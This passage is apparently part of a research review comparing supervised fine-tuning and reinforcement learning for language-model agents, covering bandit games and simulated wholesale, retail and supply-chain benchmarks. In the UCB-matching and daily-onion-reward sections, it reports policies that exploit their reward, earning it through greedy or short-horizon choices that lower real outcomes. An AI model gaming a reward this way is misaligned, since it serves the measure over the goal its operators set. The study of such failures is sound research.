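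These differences are useful evidence about reliability, but they provide little evidence about performance in unfamiliar environments. The agents worked in the same support service where they had trained, and GRPO's reward directly targeted the unsupported claims that the tests measured. The nearest test of changed conditions was a second sample of 500 conversations from two weeks later. In that sample, the judge flagged 7.1% of the GRPO agent's answers and 11.2% of the SFT agent's, but the SFT agent still addressed the customer's need more often (77.2% versus 69.3%).

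## Simulated decisions with delayed consequences

Each decision of the customer-support agent affected only one conversation. Many other decisions have a drawback now and a benefit much later, or the reverse. In theory, a model should learn to make such decisions well by copying a far-sighted expert, even though the SFT loss never measures their results. The simplest test is a game in which the player must give up some immediate reward to gather information for later.

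### Trying unfamiliar actions

In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) tested Google's Gemma2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters on multi-armed bandits. In these games, a player repeatedly presses one of several buttons, and each button gives a random reward around its own fixed average, which the player does not know. The models had 50 presses per game. With ten buttons and written reasoning, the smallest model tried only 40% of the buttons on average and the two larger ones 65%. Without written reasoning, all three tried about 25%. The models rarely tried a new button after the first ten presses and mostly kept to the best one they had found.

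A standard remedy is the upper confidence bound (UCB) method, which tries every button once and then chooses the button with the highest score. The score is the button's average payout plus a bonus that shrinks the more often the button is pressed. If the bonus is $1/\sqrt{n}$ after $n$ presses, a button that averages 0.5 over 16 presses scores 0.75, and one that averages 0.3 over four presses scores 0.8, so UCB chooses the less-pressed button.

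The 27B model could usually apply this method but often did not act on the result. When Schmied and colleagues told it to calculate the UCB scores and act on them, it identified the right button 87% of the time. In those cases, it pressed that button only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried. In one answer, it gave the untried buttons an infinite score and then pressed a green one it had already tried.

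RL with a PPO-style objective increased the rewards that the 2B and 9B models earned. The share of the ten buttons that the 2B model tried fell at first but ended 12 percentage points higher. Adding a bonus reward for each new button raised the share of buttons tried from 50% to 70%. The researchers describe RL as narrowing the gap between knowing what to do and doing it, but their figures for that gap come from the 27B model, which they did not train with RL.

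Schmied and colleagues recorded 32,000 games played by UCB, an expert that explores, and used SFT to train the 2B model on them, once with the expert's calculations and once with only its choices. Both versions did about as well as UCB, whereas RL without an expert still fell short. A model can therefore learn by imitation to give up immediate reward, even when its examples contain no reasoning.

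Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared SFT and RL on the same model, Qwen2.5-7B, in *When Greedy Wins*. They trained it on games of 50 presses and tested it on 64 games of 300 presses each. One RL version received the game's payouts as its reward, and another received a reward each time it made the same choice as UCB.

| Policy | Average payout | Pressed the best button | Games that never returned to the best button after press 150 |
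|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.79 | 63% | 0 |
| SFT on UCB | 1.05 | 81% | 4 |
| RL on payouts | 1.01 | 80% | 3 |
| RL on matching UCB | 1.05 | 86% | 6 |
| UCB itself | 1.04 | 81% | 3 |

Both SFT and RL raised the average payout, but the trained models sometimes permanently stopped choosing the best button, which the untrained model never did. The counts are too small to rank the methods. The reasoning of the RL model trained to match UCB suggests why RL can cause this. UCB normally gives a neglected button a bonus that grows slowly during the game, so the player eventually tries it again. The RL model had learned a version without this growth, which can abandon a button after a few bad results. Late in a game, UCB mostly picks the button with the highest average, so a policy can get most of the reward for matching UCB by doing the same.

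SFT was less robust than RL when the rewards changed. After training on games with rewards of only 0 or 1, the SFT model made arithmetic mistakes with negative rewards, while the RL model trained to match UCB performed well.

Bandit tasks test only one kind of foresight, which is choosing a button for the information it gives. Pressing a button does not change the rewards that any button will give later.

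### A business that remembers short deliveries

SMB Bench, by Bansal and colleagues, simulates a business in which each day's decisions change later conditions. An agent buys fruit and vegetables for a wholesaler over 90 days. The wholesaler sells 18 to 20 perishable items to walk-in shoppers and to six restaurants and caterers. Every morning the agent begins a new conversation, with the business's records and its own notebook as its only memory. It compares suppliers' prices, places orders and decides whether to cover shortfalls. If it covers them, the simulator buys the missing goods locally at about two and a half times the wholesale price.

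Each of six businesses runs under three conditions. In normal quarters, short deliveries do not affect later orders, but in customer-loss quarters, three weeks of deliveries that are 10% short reduce a customer's volume by two-thirds. In supplier-shock quarters, customers can be lost in the same way, and the cheapest supplier also becomes unreliable from day 21. The agent sees the same information on the first day in all three conditions. The final profit includes a deduction for lost customers, so the agent cannot gain by neglecting customers in the last few weeks.

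Only three of 16 frontier models earned more on average than a fixed buying rule that orders enough for expected demand plus a small buffer and never adapts. The rule made \$6,412 per quarter. GPT-6 Astra made the most of any model, at \$7,749, and Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon also beat the rule. The weakest model lost \$8,667. A scripted expert that used only records available to the agent made \$10,795.

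The rule did better partly because it bought enough produce. The nine models that Bansal and colleagues studied in detail all bought 5% to 42% less produce than the rule, and runs with smaller purchases also earned less. *StoreBench* (Raghuvanshi, Vedere and Wang, 2026) reports a similar result for a simulated online clothes shop, where none of seven frontier models matched a scripted operator on average. These rankings cannot separate the effects of SFT from those of RL, because developers commonly use both.

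### Diagnosis without action

Some of the poor results came from agents that identified a problem but did not act on it. Bansal and colleagues found 136 cases in which a model wrote a demand forecast, and in 107 of them it stocked less than 60% of that forecast. In another 50 cases, GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol wrote after a shortage that it should order more, but it did so in only eight. When the researchers replayed those quarters with the intended orders included, profit rose by 1.3% to 2.7% of sales.

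The same gap appeared in the 323 quarters when customers reacted to short deliveries. The agent wrote that its own shortfalls had caused orders to fall in 69 of these quarters (21.4%), but it also extended cover to all six customers within three mornings in only 12 (3.7% of the 323). Grok 4.7 identified the cause in 26 quarters but never extended cover in time. Claude Opus 5.5 blamed outside demand on day 33 of one quarter and turned on cover on day 71.

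The 3.7% figure understates the agents' performance because some had prevented the problem. By day 14, Gemini 4 Argon was covering everything its customers ordered and GPT-6 Astra was covering 93.5%, so they had little left to notice or correct. Of the 69 agents that made the diagnosis, 12 (about one in six) acted on it promptly, which is a fairer measure.

*STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) found that agents can also react too strongly. Its agents ordered stock for an electronics importer for 26 weeks and had to infer hidden problems, such as port congestion, from noisy reports. A score of 0 matches a simple rule that ignores the reports, and a score of 1 matches a program that estimates the probability of each problem from the same reports but is also given how often each problem occurs.

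Four models correctly named 84% to 88% of the hidden problems, usually within a week, yet their scores ranged from 0.62 to −0.23. Where problems persisted, 34% to 43% of the weeks with a correctly diagnosed problem still ended with empty shelves. But the two models with negative scores ran out of stock least often in such weeks, and their records suggest they paid too much to protect against shortages. Good decisions about delayed effects therefore depend on weighing costs as well as looking ahead.

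### Copying successful quarters

Bansal and colleagues then tried to teach an open model to make these decisions. They used SFT on 65,235 tool calls from the 44 most profitable frontier runs on four businesses. This produced the fine-tuned version of Qwen3.6-35B mentioned earlier, which predicted held-out tokens better. Each test began at day 60 of an archived quarter. The model broke down in 17 of 24 test runs and never beat the run it was continuing.

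This result is weak evidence that SFT makes a policy short-sighted. Eleven of the 17 failures were badly formatted tool calls, four broke other tool-use rules, and two ran past the output limit. The untrained model had beaten the original run only once in 24 attempts, so SFT had little room to do worse. In the seven quarters that the SFT model finished, it earned \$1,284 more than the untrained model, with a standard error of \$1,763.

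The copied records also lacked the frontier models' private reasoning but kept their many separate calls. GPT-6 Astra averaged about 26 calls a day, while a newer Qwen model averaged about seven. Even one fatal error per thousand calls would stop 63% of 1,000-call runs. This is a form of compounding error that would happen however well the model understood the business.

The RL experiment used a newer model, Qwen3.8-27B, and a prompt with more advice. Before any RL, the newer model beat the original run twice in the same 24 quarters, and nine times with the additional advice. Comparing the SFT and RL models directly would therefore credit RL with the effects of the newer model and prompt.

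### RL from replayed mornings

A full quarter is long and expensive to simulate, and its final profit depends on thousands of choices. Bansal and colleagues shortened the problem by starting from archived runs:

1. Pick a morning between day 60 and day 85 of a frontier model's quarter.
2. Replay the earlier days exactly, to restore the same stock, cash, customers and notes.
3. Let the model continue from there to the end of the quarter four times, with the same later chance events.
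4. Give a continuation a reward of 1 if it finishes with more profit than the archived run, and 0 otherwise.

Since the attempts share the same past and random events, differences in profit come from the decisions after the chosen morning. In one group that started at day 60, the archived run had lost \$3,632. Two of the four continuations lost less, and both had ordered much more stock in their first three days than the other two, which later ran short.

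The win-or-lose reward ignores the size of the difference between a continuation and the reference. One losing continuation missed the reference by only \$94 and got the same 0 as a run that crashed.

To turn the rewards into advantages, Bansal and colleagues subtract the group's average reward and divide by that average, where GRPO divides by the standard deviation:

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\bar{R}}{\bar{R}}$$

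Because the average reward is the share of attempts that succeeded, this is a pass-rate-normalised advantage. It gives more weight to rare successes.

| Wins out of 4 | GRPO advantage, win / loss | Pass-rate-normalised advantage, win / loss | Update scale, GRPO | Update scale, pass-rate-normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +1.73 / −0.58 | +3.00 / −1.00 | 0.43 | 0.75 |
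| 2 | +1.00 / −1.00 | +1.00 / −1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | +0.58 / −1.73 | +0.33 / −1.00 | 0.43 | 0.25 |

The formula comes from *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Tajwar, Zeng and colleagues, 2026). Let $p$ be the probability that the model succeeds from a given starting point. Ordinary RL maximises $p$, while this method aims to maximise $\log p$, whose gradient is $1/p$ times as large. A starting point with a 10% success rate should therefore count ten times as much as it does in ordinary RL, but with only four attempts the factor is about 2.7.

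Tajwar and colleagues also prove that the gradient of $\log p$ equals the average SFT gradient over the model's own successful outputs. With unlimited samples, this form of RL would therefore be the same as SFT on the model's current successes, with every starting point weighted equally. It would still differ from copying an expert because the model produces the examples itself.

The training run was very small, with four updates of 16 continuations each. The model could learn from half of the 16 starting mornings, because those produced both wins and losses.

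### Why dollar rewards went wrong

Bansal and colleagues also tried rewarding the profit itself, which would seem more informative. They calculated each continuation's advantage as its profit, in thousands of dollars, minus the average profit of the other three. They counted a run that crashed as a loss of \$65,000.

Suppose that one of four continuations crashes and the other three each lose \$20,000. Each survivor is compared with the average of the remaining continuations, a loss of \$35,000, so it gets an advantage of +15 (in thousands of dollars). Training then makes the survivor's decisions more likely, even if the archived buyer did far better from the same morning. In the experiment, 26 survivors of this kind had an average advantage of 15.3.

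From the same starting mornings, the share of continuations that finished fell from 100% to 69% over four updates with dollar rewards. With win-or-lose rewards, it ended at 94%. Outputs also became much longer with dollar rewards. Bansal and colleagues suspect that the large advantages reinforced long-winded runs that finished just within the output limit. This explanation may be incomplete, because the crashed run in the example gets an advantage of −45, which should discourage crashes. The two versions also scaled their advantages differently. A smaller penalty for crashing might have avoided the problem.

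### Results on an unseen business

The final test used a sixth business that was not used in training or in writing the prompts. The untrained and trained versions of Qwen3.8-27B each ran it for 12 quarters with identical instructions.

| Measure | Untrained | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Average profit | −\$5,984 | −\$4,495 |
| Times per quarter that the agent switched off customer protection | 5.8 | 1.0 |
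| Quarters with all customers covered from the first day | 10 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Quarters with a loss above \$10,000 | 3 of 12 | 1 of 12 |
| Recognised that empty shelves hide demand | 84.7% | 85.6% |

RL made the agent act more consistently but barely changed how often it recognised hidden demand. The average gain of \$1,489 is uncertain, with a standard error of \$1,133, and one pair of supplier-shock quarters accounts for 60% of it.

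The result is also weaker evidence of foresight than it seems. Both versions were instructed to cover every customer from the first morning and told that leading buyers seldom switch cover off. Training therefore improved how steadily the agent followed advice that researchers had worked out from earlier records. In the four customer-loss quarters, the untrained model had no shortfalls and the trained one had shortfalls of 7 kilograms, so the delayed loss of customers was hardly a factor.

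Rewriting the prompt had a larger effect than RL. On the business that Bansal and colleagues used for development, the new prompt changed the untrained model's average from a loss of \$8,599 to a profit of \$1,216. RL then added \$1,203, with a standard error of \$2,562, but leaving out a single failed run puts the untrained model ahead.

On the unseen business, the trained agent still planned its stock poorly. It held enough stock for 0.89 days on average, although deliveries took 1.32 days, and it spent \$11,868 per quarter on emergency purchases, compared with \$4,190 for GPT-6 Astra. About 90% of the agent's emergency spending happened when ordinary suppliers had affordable offers that it had not used. This was partly because the prompt advised small, frequent orders of items that would soon have to be sold at a discount.

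RL on the results of whole runs has also helped in other simulated businesses. Qwen3.5-27B's average score on new *StoreBench* tasks rose from 0.136 to 0.373 after GRPO on five other tasks. However, all the tasks involved the same shop, and a script that did nothing but ship every order scored higher, at 0.463. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) used the Beer Game, in which a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory order from one another and wait about two weeks for deliveries. Small changes in one agent's orders can grow into large swings further up the chain. GRPO with a reward for the whole chain made extreme costs rarer and orders more stable. Both results compare RL only with the model before fine-tuning, so they do not show how well SFT would have done.

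### A reward that ends each morning

RL can also make a policy short-sighted. In the experiment mentioned earlier, it raised a daily ordering score but lowered the quarter's profit. Bansal and colleagues ran this experiment before they trained on whole continuations. It covered only one decision, how many onions to order after a shortage, and the gains did not carry over to other businesses.

The daily score left out how orders affect one another. Items on the same truck share a minimum-order fee, unsold stock ages, and money spent on onions cannot be spent on anything else. A larger onion order could therefore score well that day but make the whole business less profitable. The policy had learned what the reward measured, just as a policy trained to match UCB's individual choices learned to choose greedily.

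### Isolating the training method

None of these experiments trains the same model with SFT and RL on decisions that affect the business later. SMB Bench would suit this comparison because it can replay any morning exactly. The scripted expert would be a better teacher than the frontier models because it earns more than any of them and uses only records that the agent can see. A program could also write out the calculation behind each of its orders, as Schmied and colleagues did for UCB.

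Every version would start from the same model, after brief practice with the tools, so that formatting errors would not determine the result. The prompt would explain the tools and accounts but include no instruction to protect customers. Comparing five kinds of training would distinguish between the main explanations.

| Training | What it would help to isolate |
|---|---|
| SFT on the expert's runs, with its calculations | Whether plain imitation is enough |
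| SFT on the expert's corrections to the model's own runs | The benefit of practising in situations the model itself creates |
| SFT on the model's own winning continuations | The benefit of on-policy examples without learning from failures |
| RL on profit to the end of the quarter | The benefit of also learning from failures |
| RL on each day's profit | The effect of a reward with a short horizon |

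DAgger, in which an expert corrects the model's own runs, may be a strong competitor to RL. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on a software-repair test, DAgger beat the best alternative by 3.9 percentage points with a 4-billion-parameter model and by 3.6 with an 8-billion-parameter one. The versions being compared would also need similar resources. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) notes that training recipes for agents often change several things at once, such as who begins each run and which runs the trainer keeps. It counts the resources used to produce the teacher's output separately from those used to train on it, which would be useful here too.

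The most important change would be to vary the delay while keeping the loss the same size. For example, a short delivery could lose the business \$3,000 in orders two, ten or thirty days later. If SFT made the model short-sighted, the SFT version would protect customers when the loss came after two days but not after thirty, even though its expert protected them in both cases. A model that neglected customers equally at every delay would have a different problem, such as failing to act on what it knew.

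The test would also need normal quarters, in which short deliveries cause no later loss. An agent that had only learned to cover every customer would waste money in these quarters, even though it would look far-sighted in the others. Replaying missed actions, as Bansal and colleagues did with the restocking notes, would show whether a different decision would have helped.

If results varied as much as they did on the sixth business, an experiment would need about 55 quarters per version, rather than twelve, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of \$1,489. It would also need several unseen businesses and several training runs of each kind, because Bansal and colleagues' result comes from one trained model on one business.
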